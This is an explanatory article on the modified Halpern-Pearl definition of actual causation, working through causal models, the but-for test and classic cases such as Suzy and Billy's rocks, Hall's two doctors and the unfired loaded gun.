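# When an agent's action is a cause: the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation

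## Causal models, the but-for test and the modified definition

Actual causation is causation between particular events, as when a person's throw breaks a bottle or a car's faulty brakes cause last night's crash. Philosophers contrast it with general causation, which holds between kinds of event, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". A general claim can be true without settling a particular case, since one smoker's lung cancer may have come from the asbestos he worked with. Scientists mostly look for general claims, while courts, historians and accident investigators usually want to know which of the many things that came before a single event caused it.

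The modified Halpern-Pearl definition is an attempt to answer that question exactly. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, set it out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), revising two versions he had published with Judea Pearl in 2001 and 2005. The three versions remain the most influential account of actual causation, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on general causation.

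The definition keeps the old legal but-for test ("but for this act, would it have happened?") and changes the conditions under which one may apply it. Its users must already know what happened and how the events depend on one another before they can work out which events were causes. They therefore could not use it to discover from hospital records whether smoking is dangerous.

### The but-for test in law and philosophy

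The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that Anglo-American law conventionally splits causation into two requirements, cause-in-fact and proximate cause. Under the second, a court may let a defendant off because the link between act and harm was too remote, freakish or coincidental. The dominant test for cause-in-fact is the but-for test, under which the defendant's act is a cause if the harm would not have come about without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2020), writing for the US Supreme Court in the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. In Gorsuch's example, two cars collide because the defendant ran a red light and the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause because the collision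 would not have happened without it.

In philosophy the but-for idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Hume did not develop the idea, but David Lewis built a theory on it in *Causation* (1973). Lewis held that if one event would not have occurred without another, the second is a cause of the first. More generally, he defined a cause as an event that starts a chain leading to the effect, in which each event would not have occurred without the one before. On this definition, an event can be a cause even if the effect would have occurred without it.

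An example with two assassins shows why Lewis wanted chains of dependence. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), both take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds his fire. Had the first assassin not acted, the second would have killed the dictator, so the but-for test does not count the first assassin's act as a cause of the death. This is preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Lewis's answer is to trace a chain through the bullet in mid-air. The bullet would not have been there without the first assassin, and by the time it was in flight the second had given up his chance to shoot, so the death depended on the bullet. Courts reach the same verdict without the theory, holding the person who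 preempted the backup liable for the harm, but not the backup.

Halpern and Pearl kept Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference, but dropped his chains of causal dependence. They also use equations to work out what would have happened, whereas Lewis compared whole possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. He admitted that this similarity relation was vague.

### A forest fire as a causal model

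An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Suppose that neither the match nor the lightning alone would have burned it down. Halpern models this with three variables, each with the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no": MD (the arsonist drops a match), L (lightning strikes) and FF (there is a forest fire). These variables are endogenous, which means that the model's equations determine their values.

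Something has to start the model off. Why the arsonist came to the forest with a match, and why there was a storm, are matters the model does not go into. It sums them up in an exogenous variable U, whose value comes from outside. Here U is a pair (i, j), where i is 1 if circumstances are such that the arsonist drops the match and j is 1 if they are such that lightning strikes. There is one equation for each endogenous variable:

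- MD = i
- L = j
- FF = min(L, MD)

The last equation gives FF the smaller of the two values, so there is a fire only if L and MD are both 1. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables, and it fixes everything that actually happens in the model. In the story the context is (1, 1), so MD = 1 and L = 1, and therefore FF = 1.

A causal model M consists of a signature and a set of equations. The signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the values each can take. In each equation, the left-hand side depends on the right-hand side, but not the reverse. If X = Y + U, with Y = 3 and U = 2, then X is 5, but it does not follow that Y would have been different if someone had forced X to be 7. Pearl takes such equations to describe the basic mechanisms of a system, while other philosophers read them as bundles of "if … then" statements, though the calculations are the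 same on both readings. On the second reading, the equation for the fire contains four statements, one for each combination of match and lightning.

To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had not dropped his match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, leave every other equation unchanged and solve again. This is called an intervention and is written MD ← 0. The table gives the results of three interventions in the context (1, 1).

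| | MD (match) | L (lightning) | FF (fire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MD ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FF ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the direction of influence. If a helicopter had doused the trees in time, the lightning would still have struck and the match would still have fallen. An intervention changes only variables downstream of it. This works because Halpern restricts the definition to models without feedback, whose endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given the context, one can then solve the equations in that order, and there is exactly one solution.

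People sometimes reason backward from a hypothetical change to its causes ("if he hadn't dropped the match, he must have had a change of heart, and then he would have called the fire brigade"). Causal models don't allow such reasoning, but *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the definition to frameworks that do.

### The three clauses

The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in the model M in context u. A bracket in front of a statement marks an intervention, so (M, u) ⊨ [MD ← 0] FF = 0 means that there would have been no fire if the arsonist had not dropped the match. X may be one variable or several, and x is the value or values that X actually has. The outcome φ may be a single event or any combination of events formed with "and", "or" and "not".

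X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2. For some alternative setting x′ of X, and some set W of endogenous variables outside X, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w lists the values that the variables in W actually have.
- AC3. X is minimal: no strict subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both took place. On a clear night, in the context (1, 0), the arsonist drops a match to start a fire, but nothing burns, so he did not cause a fire. In this context, the absence of lightning, L = 0, is a cause of the forest's survival.

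AC2 is the necessity requirement and contains nearly all of the definition's content. It requires that there be some alternative value for X, and some set of variables W (possibly empty), such that the outcome no longer occurs when one changes X while holding the variables in W fixed. Holding a variable fixed means keeping it at its actual value by intervention, even if the change to X would otherwise have altered it. For example, if lightning struck, one may hold the strike fixed but may not suppose that it didn't happen. The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed such suppositions, subject to a further condition, but Halpern removed that option in 2015. The variables held fixed, their values and the alternative value of X together form a witness, written (W, w, x′), and AC2 holds if there is at least one witness.

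Halpern and Pass concede that freezing facts in this way looks ad hoc at first, but they read the definition as a conditional form of the but-for test. On this reading, A is a cause of B if, given some true fact C, B would not have happened but for A. In their example, an applicant's gender affects a loan decision along two paths, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks men and women are. To find the effect of gender through salary, one can hold the lender's judgement of reliability at its actual value, change the gender, and let the salary and the decision change accordingly.

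*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which adopts the modified definition, gives a case in which the but-for test misses a cause. Changing gender alone does not change the outcome, because an intermediate variable that records a failed check also changes. When that variable is held at its actual value, changing gender does change the outcome, so gender is an actual cause. In the same model, credit is not a cause, no matter which variables are held fixed.

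Examples like these show that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if one fact had been different while another stayed the same. AC2 lets us hold any true fact fixed, though, and the examples don't show that this is always sensible. Several of the definition's disputed verdicts result from this freedom. One proposed remedy is to rank situations by normality, meaning how typical or expected they are.

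AC3 keeps irrelevant events from being included in a cause. Suppose the arsonist sneezed as he dropped the match, and the model includes a variable for the sneeze that no other variable depends on. The sneeze alone fails AC2, because the forest burns with or without it, whatever one holds fixed. But the pair "dropped the match and sneezed" satisfies AC1 and AC2, because both things happened and there is no fire if one changes both. Without AC3, the pair would be a cause of the fire, and so would the match together with anything else that happened that night. AC3 excludes the pair because dropping the match satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

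For the same reason, the match and the lightning are two separate causes of this fire, not one joint cause. A joint cause arises only when no smaller group of its events would qualify as a cause, as can happen when either of two acts would have been enough for the outcome. Each event in a joint cause is part of a cause. A single event always satisfies AC3, because the only smaller group is empty, and changing nothing leaves the outcome as it was.

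### Every but-for cause is a cause

Every but-for cause is also a cause under the modified definition. Halpern gives a short proof. Let X = x be a but-for cause of φ. Then X = x and φ both occurred, so AC1 holds, and there is some alternative x′ with (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ. Choose the empty set for W. With nothing held fixed, AC2 is just the but-for condition, and the witness is (∅, ∅, x′). AC3 holds automatically because X = x is a single event. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also presents but-for causes as the special case in which the set of frozen facts is empty.

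In the forest example, MD ← 0 prevents the fire and so does L ← 0, so the match and the lightning are each a cause. The earlier versions of the definition also count every but-for cause as a cause. The versions therefore differ only on outcomes that would have happened even without the candidate cause, and most of the critics' objections concern such outcomes too.

Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one. He thinks the most one can do is show that a definition is useful, which in practice means testing it on cases. Some cases are better tests than others. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, separate two kinds. When a machine of known design gives the wrong output, there is a fact about which component caused the error, and a definition that picks the wrong component is mistaken. In law and everyday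 life, people's judgements vary with how one describes the events, and moral opinion gets mixed in. Rosenberg and Glymour still think some judgements connecting cause and responsibility are firm enough that a theory which violates them should be rejected.

### An agent's action as a variable

The three clauses do not mention agents. The variable MD represents the arsonist's act and has the same status as the lightning, and swapping the two in the equation for the fire would not change any verdict. His motives, knowledge and hopes have no separate role. If the model includes them, they are either further variables or part of the context.

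The range of an action variable lists what the agent could have done, and it can include more than two options. A voter's action in an election has one value for each candidate. The modeller's choice of range can determine whether the action counts as a cause, because AC2 needs only one alternative that removes the outcome. For example, a guard whispers a warning that nobody hears. If his only alternative in the model is silence, his whispering is not a cause of nobody hearing the warning. If the range also includes shouting, it is a cause. For a single event, adding alternatives in this way can turn a non-cause into a cause but never the reverse.

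Omissions need no special treatment either. Not dropping the match is the value MD = 0, and a value of 0 can be a cause just as a value of 1 can. Rosenberg and Glymour accordingly describe an event as "a happening or non-happening". If a gardener fails to water the plants and they die, the failure is a but-for cause of their death. If the model also includes a neighbour who could have watered the plants, the neighbour's failure is a but-for cause too, although watering them was never the neighbour's job. In law, however, there is usually no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even where the harm would not have happened but for the failure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The exceptions cover people with a special status or undertaking, and people who created the danger.

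The difference between the gardener and the neighbour is one reason not to read "cause" as "culprit". Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that causation is all-or-nothing, while responsibility and blame come in degrees, and he defines them separately. Blame depends on what the agent believed. In his survey slides, *Actual Causality*, Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame for it, though a court would also want to know what the doctor should have known.

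The slides also contain a case in which people who caused nothing still bear some blame. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One has live bullets and nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live ones. Only the marksman with the live bullets is a cause of the death. But as far as each marksman knew before firing, there was a one-in-ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 on Halpern's measure.

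### Checking a case by hand

To test whether an agent's action caused an outcome, one can go through the clauses in a fixed order.

1. Write down the equations and the context, and work out the actual value of every variable. Make sure that the action and the outcome both occurred.
2. Change the action to each of its alternatives, with nothing held fixed. If the outcome disappears, the action is a but-for cause and the search is over.
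3. If it does not, hold other variables at their actual values, one set after another, and change the action again each time. A set that makes the outcome disappear supplies a witness, and the action is a cause.
4. If the action fails alone, try it together with other events. Where such a group passes, check every smaller group inside it. The group is a cause only if none of them passes.

The third step can be long. With two other variables there are four sets to try, including the empty set, and with ten there are 1,024. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed witness can be checked quickly, but finding one may require searching through many candidates. The philosophers' cases are small enough to work through by hand, but the programs and databases to which computer scientists want to apply the definition can involve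 hundreds of variables.

Here is the procedure at work on a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, which Halpern uses in the slides. A patient has a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor treats him. Had she forgotten, Tuesday's doctor would have done it. One dose cures and two doses kill. Let MT and TT stand for treatment on Monday and on Tuesday, with the equation TT = 1 − MT. The patient's condition depends on both:

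| MT | TT | Patient's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | well on Tuesday and Wednesday (what happened) |
| 0 | 1 | sick on Tuesday, well on Wednesday |
| 0 | 0 | sick on both days |
| 1 | 1 | well on Tuesday, dead on Wednesday |

The Tuesday doctor's omission is a but-for cause of the patient's being alive on Wednesday. The patient was already treated on Monday, so if TT were set to 1, he would get a second dose and die.

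If MT is set to 0 with nothing held fixed, Tuesday's doctor treats the patient, who is alive on Wednesday. If TT is also held at its actual value of 0, nobody treats him and he is sick on both days, but he is still alive because the disease is not fatal. The only other variable that could be held fixed is his condition, and fixing that would keep him alive by stipulation. Pairing Monday's treatment with Tuesday's omission does not help, because the omission passes the test alone and the pair therefore fails AC3. So Monday's treatment caused the patient to be well on Tuesday morning and caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat him, but it did not cause him to be alive on Wednesday.

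Lewis's chains, extended to omissions, make Monday's treatment a cause of the patient's survival, because Tuesday's omission depended on the treatment and his survival depended on the omission. Under Halpern's definition, by contrast, a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final effect. That seems right for this patient, since the disease was never going to kill him and only a second dose could have.

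## Two children throw rocks at one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Most people judge that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. But the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, as does Billy's, so the test does not distinguish between them.

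This is preemption, as with the two assassins, but it is harder to handle. The second assassin gave up before the dictator died, so there was a time when the death depended on the bullet in mid-air. Billy's rock, however, is already on its way when Suzy's lands, and if hers had vanished in flight, his would have broken the bottle. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, so Lewis's chain of dependence cannot be completed. Lewis's *Causation As Influence* (2000) notes that the only step missing from Billy's side is his rock hitting an intact bottle. Lewis called such cases late preemption, and cases like the assassins' early preemption.

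In the same paper Lewis tried a different answer based on small changes to the cause. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the bottle would have shattered slightly earlier. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, doubt that causation can depend on differences in timing. In their example, Joe is disappointed on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken and he cannot drink his chocolate cocktail from it. Suzy's throw caused his disappointment too, though he would have been disappointed at the same time and in the same way if Billy alone had thrown.

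### Three variables are too few

The obvious model has three endogenous variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). The equation for BS is BS = max(ST, BT), so the bottle shatters if at least one child throws. In the actual context, both children throw.

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, points out that this model gives every variable its correct value and implies only true statements about what would have happened. But ST and BT play the same role in the equation, so any definition that makes Suzy's throw a cause in this model must also make Billy's a cause.

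Under the modified definition, neither throw is a cause by itself. If ST is set to 0, the bottle still shatters because BT is 1, and holding BT at its actual value doesn't change that. The same is true with the children swapped. Setting both to 0 prevents the shattering, so the two throws form a joint cause and each is part of it. The 2005 version also treats the throws alike, but it counts each as a cause on its own.

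The model is at fault because its three variables fit two different stories. In one, the rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, so the children should be treated alike. In the other, Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, finds the same ambiguity in several published counterexamples to the 2005 version. For each, he describes two stories that fit the example but lead to different judgements, and adds variables to distinguish them.

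Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. They compare this with evidence in court. A lawyer might show that one of two gunmen killed the victim by showing that the bullet entered from the left, when the other gunman's would have entered from the right.

A quick way to add the missing information is to give BS three values: 0 if the bottle stays intact, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it and 2 if Billy's does. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of BS = 1. Halpern and Pearl say that this "borders on cheating", because one has to know the cause before one can assign the value. It also changes the question from whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter to whether it caused the bottle to shatter from her rock. Without her throw the bottle still shatters (BS = 1 or BS = 2), and in this model her throw alone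 is still not a cause of the shattering.

### Who hit the bottle

Their preferred model adds two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The exogenous variable is again a pair (i, j), where i settles whether Suzy throws and j whether Billy does. The five equations are:

- ST = i
- BT = j
- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

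According to the fourth equation, Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit it. The table shows what happens in the context (1, 1) and after three changes.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. In the third row, BH stays at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With BH fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. In symbols, (M, (1, 1)) ⊨ [ST ← 0, BH ← 0] BS = 0. This meets the necessity requirement AC2. The witness is ({BH}, 0, 0), which lists the variable held fixed, its value, and the alternative value of ST. Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering.

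Suzy's rock hitting the bottle is also a cause, by the same witness. If we set SH to 0 and hold nothing fixed, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. Lewis's chain from Suzy's throw to the shattering therefore fails here, because the shattering did not depend on the hit, even though the hit depended on the throw.

### Why Billy's throw is not even part of a cause

Setting BT to 0 changes no other variable, as the last row of the table shows. Billy's rock doesn't hit an intact bottle whether or not he throws it. Holding a variable at its actual value matters only if the variable would otherwise have changed, so the bottle shatters whichever of the sixteen possible sets of variables we hold fixed while changing Billy's throw.

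The same argument would work for Billy's throw only if we could hold SH at 0. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because it holds variables only at their actual values and Suzy's rock did hit the bottle. The 2005 version does allow us to suppose that Suzy didn't throw, and then whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. That version therefore needs an extra condition, which the modified definition doesn't need, to keep his throw from counting as a cause. Checking the condition means going through many ways of dividing up the variables. Halpern works through one of them and leaves the rest to the reader.

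In the five-variable model, Billy's throw is not part of any cause of the shattering, although it was half of one in the three-variable model. Changing both throws saves the bottle, so the pair satisfies AC2. But Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 on its own, so the pair fails AC3, the minimality clause. The same happens with any other group that includes Billy's throw, such as his throw together with Suzy's hit. His not throwing can only help by keeping BH at 0. If we drop his throw from the group and hold BH at 0 directly, changing the smaller group has the same effect.

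### Pointing to what actually happened

Halpern based the restriction to actual values on how people defend the verdict. If someone asks why we blame the broken bottle on Suzy and not on Billy, we answer that her rock hit it and his didn't. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had stayed at home, which we don't usually do when we explain the verdict. Halpern's revision limits the argument to the kind of facts we would actually cite.

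The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had suggested the same treatment of the case fourteen years earlier, in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). He observed that if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed intact.

In this strange situation, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and nothing is in the way, but his rock does not hit it. The strangeness does not affect the verdict under the three clauses, because we can intervene on a variable without explaining how the result could come about. It does cause trouble once we add a ranking of situations by normality.

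### Is holding facts fixed ad hoc?

Halpern and Pass argue that the rule has a basis beyond giving the right answer about Suzy, because people already hold facts fixed whenever they ask how one thing affects another along a particular path. In their loan example, we might accept gender affecting the decision through salary but not through the lender's stereotype about who repays. Changing gender while holding salary fixed isolates the effect of the stereotype, which is presumably what a court hearing a discrimination case would want to know.

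Suzy's throw also works along two paths. It breaks the bottle along ST → SH → BS and protects it from Billy's rock along ST → SH → BH → BS. These effects cancel out, so the bottle breaks whether or not she throws, and her throw fails the but-for test. Holding BH at 0 blocks the protective path and leaves the destructive one. We would use the same rule to look for discrimination in lending, which is good evidence that it wasn't invented just to give the right verdict on Suzy.

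Halpern and Pass use this idea to build a more general definition, which does not require equations and applies to any framework that can evaluate statements about what would have happened. For A to be a cause of B, there must be a true statement C, from some permitted class, such that if A had been false and C had still been true, B would have been false. This clause replaces AC2, and the definition's other two clauses correspond to AC1 and AC3.

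In the bottle case, A is "Suzy threw", B is "the bottle shattered" and C is "Billy's rock did not hit the bottle". Halpern and Pass prove that if C can only consist of statements giving variables' actual values, joined by "and", the general definition agrees with the modified definition in every causal model.

C has to be limited because, if it could be any true statement, every event that happened would pass the test for being a cause of every other. For any two events A and B that both happened, C could be "A happened or B didn't", which is true because A happened. If A had not happened and C had still been true, B could not have happened, so A would pass the test for being a cause of B.

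Subtler uses of "or" also cause trouble. Halpern and Pass consider the statement "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's rock did not hit", which is true because Billy's didn't. Now suppose that Billy doesn't throw and that this statement is still true. Their rule for such suppositions allows any combination of values that makes the statement true, including the one in which neither rock hits. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. The analogy with paths doesn't rule this statement out. Halpern's appeal to what actually happened is a better reason to exclude it, because the statement lets one suppose that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit.

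The choice of C also determines how far one may reason backward. In Lewis's framework, the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw could be one in which the children never started the game, so Suzy doesn't throw either. The bottle then survives, which makes Billy's throw a cause. Including in C the background circumstances that led both children to throw restores the usual verdict that Billy's throw is not a cause.

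The general definition, applied to Lewis's worlds, can also give a different result from Halpern's modified definition when there are no "or" statements. In Halpern and Pass's example, Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb. A secret 100-digit code would defuse it, but he runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code. Under the general definition, it depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, and if he doesn't know the code, running away is not a cause. Halpern and Pass find the general definition's answer more reasonable here, but they prefer the modified definition's answer if the code has only one digit, since Bob could have tried every digit.

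### Hitchcock's rule of a single path

The idea of isolating a path is older than the modified definition. In Hitchcock's 2001 theory, a path from one variable to another is active if the second still depends on the first when we hold every intermediate variable on the other paths at its actual value. One event is a cause of another if an active path connects them in an appropriate model. An appropriate model implies nothing false about what would have happened, does not represent two aspects of one event as cause and effect, and leaves out possibilities too remote to take seriously.

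Hitchcock's main example of preemption is a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and the victim dies. Lewis would have to imagine the trainee's bullet vanishing in mid-air, but Hitchcock thinks that is not how anyone decides that the trainee caused the death. It is easier to hold fixed that the supervisor didn't shoot and ask what would have happened if the trainee hadn't either. The rule also gives the right answers about the bottle. Suzy's path, ST → SH → BS, is active when one holds BH at 0, whereas Billy's only path, BT → BH → BS, is inactive.

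In any given model, a cause under Hitchcock's rule is also a cause under Halpern's definition, because the variables that Hitchcock holds fixed supply a witness. But a cause under Halpern's definition may not be one under Hitchcock's rule, because Hitchcock requires everything off the chosen path to stay fixed, while Halpern lets the user choose how much to hold fixed, including nothing. Halpern shows why this matters with a model of four variables, in which B = A, C = A and D = max(B, C). For instance, A could be a switch that is on and controls two lamps, B and C, with D = 1 if the room is lit.

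| | A (switch) | B (lamp) | C (lamp) | D (room lit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ← 0, C ← 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0, B ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the switch had been off, the room would have been dark, so the switch's being on is a but-for cause of the light. But to test the path through lamp B, Hitchcock has to keep lamp C on, and the room stays lit even with the switch off. The same happens when he tests the path through C, because he has to keep B on. Neither path is active, so his rule wrongly implies that the switch did not cause the room to be lit. Halpern's definition avoids this error because it lets us choose the second row, where nothing is held fixed.

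Hitchcock had two possible ways out. He says in a footnote that we sometimes judge causation by the net effect along all paths, or along some of them, and the net effect of the switch is clear. But he doesn't say when to use each standard. He also offers a weaker rule, mainly for overdetermination, which lets variables off the path take values they didn't actually have, as long as this doesn't change the later variables on the path. We could then suppose that lamp C was off, which changes neither lamp B nor the light in the room, and the path through B becomes active. Halpern accepts that this solves the problem, but objects that it abandons the restriction to actual values, which brings the rule closer to the 2001 version and exposes it to other difficulties.

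### Do the added variables build in the answer?

The verdict on Suzy depends on the variables SH and BH, and the equation for BH gives her rock priority over Billy's. Halpern and Pearl themselves raise the objection that whoever wrote that equation had already decided who broke the bottle.

One reply is to let the context determine whose rock arrives first. Halpern and Pass describe a model with twelve contexts, which add a third number, k, to i and j. When both children throw, Suzy's rock arrives first if k = 1, Billy's arrives first if k = 2, and they arrive together if k = 3. The equations can then have the same form for both children. Each child's rock hits if the child throws, unless the other child also throws and the other rock arrives first. When both throw, Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's is not if k = 1, the reverse is true if k = 2, and the two throws are a joint cause if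 k = 3. Because the same equations give all three results, none of the results can be built into them. Halpern notes that nothing else in the analysis changes.

Halpern and Pearl also offer a model that does without variables for whose rock hit. It uses the same two laws at every moment. The bottle is hit if someone throws at that moment and it has not already shattered, and it is shattered if it was shattered before or is hit now. To keep things simple, a rock arrives at the moment it is thrown. Suzy throws at the first moment and Billy at the second, which gives these equations (leaving out a third moment, when nobody throws):

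- H1 = ST
- BS1 = H1
- H2 = min(BT, 1 − BS1)
- BS2 = max(BS1, H2)

H1 and H2 record whether the bottle is hit at each moment, and BS1 and BS2 whether it is in pieces by then. Halpern and Pearl analyse this model with the 2005 version, but the modified definition gives the same verdicts:

| | ST | BT | H1 | BS1 | H2 | BS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
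| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, H2 ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The witness for Suzy is the fact that nothing hit the bottle at the second moment. Once again, changing Billy's throw changes nothing else. The modeller supplies the order of the throws and the fact that a shattered bottle can't be hit, and a bystander could report both without any opinion about causes. Hitchcock makes a similar point in his 2021 chapter, where he says that the equations of the five-variable model don't by themselves show that Suzy's throw was the actual cause, because showing that also requires a definition of actual causation.

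These replies meet the objection that the model assumes its own conclusion, but they do not show that adding detail is always harmless. Verdicts can change with the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl found an awkward case in the model with moments. A noise makes Suzy throw slightly late, though still before Billy, so her rock hits the bottle between the first moment and the second. Intuitively, the noise delayed the shattering but did not cause it.

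Under both the 2005 version without further restrictions and the modified definition, however, the noise is a cause of the bottle's shattering. Suppose we hold fixed that nothing hit the bottle at the first moment and that Billy's rock never hit it, and then remove the noise. Suzy now throws on time, so her rock doesn't hit late. It would have hit at the first moment, but we are holding that hit at 0, so the bottle doesn't shatter.

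For such problems, Halpern and Pearl let the modeller declare some combinations of values impermissible. An obvious candidate here is an accurate throw at an intact bottle that fails to hit it. But the modified definition can't exclude that combination everywhere, because in the witness that shows Suzy's throw to be a cause, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock doesn't hit it.

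## A loaded gun that is never fired

A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. C's shot caused the death and A's loading did not, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded. Even the but-for test gives the right answer here, because the prisoner would have lived without C's shot but would still have died without A's loading.

Yet A's loading is a cause of the death under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition. Mark Hopkins and Pearl noticed the problem, which led to the updated definition of 2005. Halpern's modified definition of 2015 solves it more simply.

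The model has one variable for each person's action and one for the death. The variable A is 1 if person A loads person B's gun, B is 1 if person B shoots, C is 1 if person C loads and shoots, and D is 1 if the prisoner dies. The equation for the death is D = (A and B) or C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B ← 1, C ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0, B ← 1, C ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
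| C ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Supposing what did not happen

The original definition, unlike the modified one, let us suppose variables had values other than their actual ones. Halpern and Pearl wanted this for cases such as two arsonists who each drop a match when either match alone would have burned down the forest. One match makes a difference only if we suppose the other was not dropped.

Unlimited freedom to suppose would let in too many causes, so Halpern and Pearl split AC2 into two parts. To apply it, we divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause X and is meant to contain the variables that carry its effect to the outcome φ. W contains the rest. Let z\* stand for the actual values of the variables in Z. The original AC2 requires that there be some such division, some alternative value x′ for X and some values w for W, actual or not, for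 which both of these hold:

- AC2(a). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC2(b). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z.

AC1 and AC3 are the same as in the modified definition. AC2(a), the necessity clause, requires that changing X removes the outcome in the supposed situation. AC2(b), the sufficiency clause, requires that in the same supposed situation the outcome occurs when X has its actual value, and still occurs if we reset any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

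The sufficiency clause keeps Billy's throw from being a cause of the broken bottle. If Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so AC2(a) holds. But if we also reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle does not break even though Billy throws, so AC2(b) fails.

A simpler clause would require every variable in Z to keep its actual value under the supposition. Halpern and Pearl use an example to explain why they did not adopt it. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine records a total of 2. If we suppose that one of them voted against it, the measure still passes, but the total drops to 1, so the simpler clause would prevent either vote from being a cause. AC2(b) therefore requires only that the outcome stay the same. Ned Hall's "H-account", a variant of the definition, does require the variables along the causal path to keep their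 values, and Halpern rejects it because of this example.

### How the loader became a cause

A's loading counts as a cause under the original definition because we can put B and C in W and suppose that B shot and C did not. In that case, if A had not loaded the gun, the prisoner would have lived (the third row of the table), so AC2(a) holds. With the gun loaded, he dies (the second row). The only variables in Z are A and D, and he still dies if either is set back to its actual value of 1, so AC2(b) also holds.

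This argument needs two false suppositions at once. Taking away C's shot saves the prisoner, and adding B's shot kills him again by a route that needs A's help. The updated definition blocks the argument by requiring sufficiency under every part of the supposition as well as under the whole:

- AC2(bᵘ). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

We can now take away C's shot and leave B as he was. As the last row of the table shows, A has loaded the gun, nobody shoots, and the prisoner lives, so AC2(bᵘ) fails. No other supposition would help, because A's loading matters only if B shoots and C doesn't.

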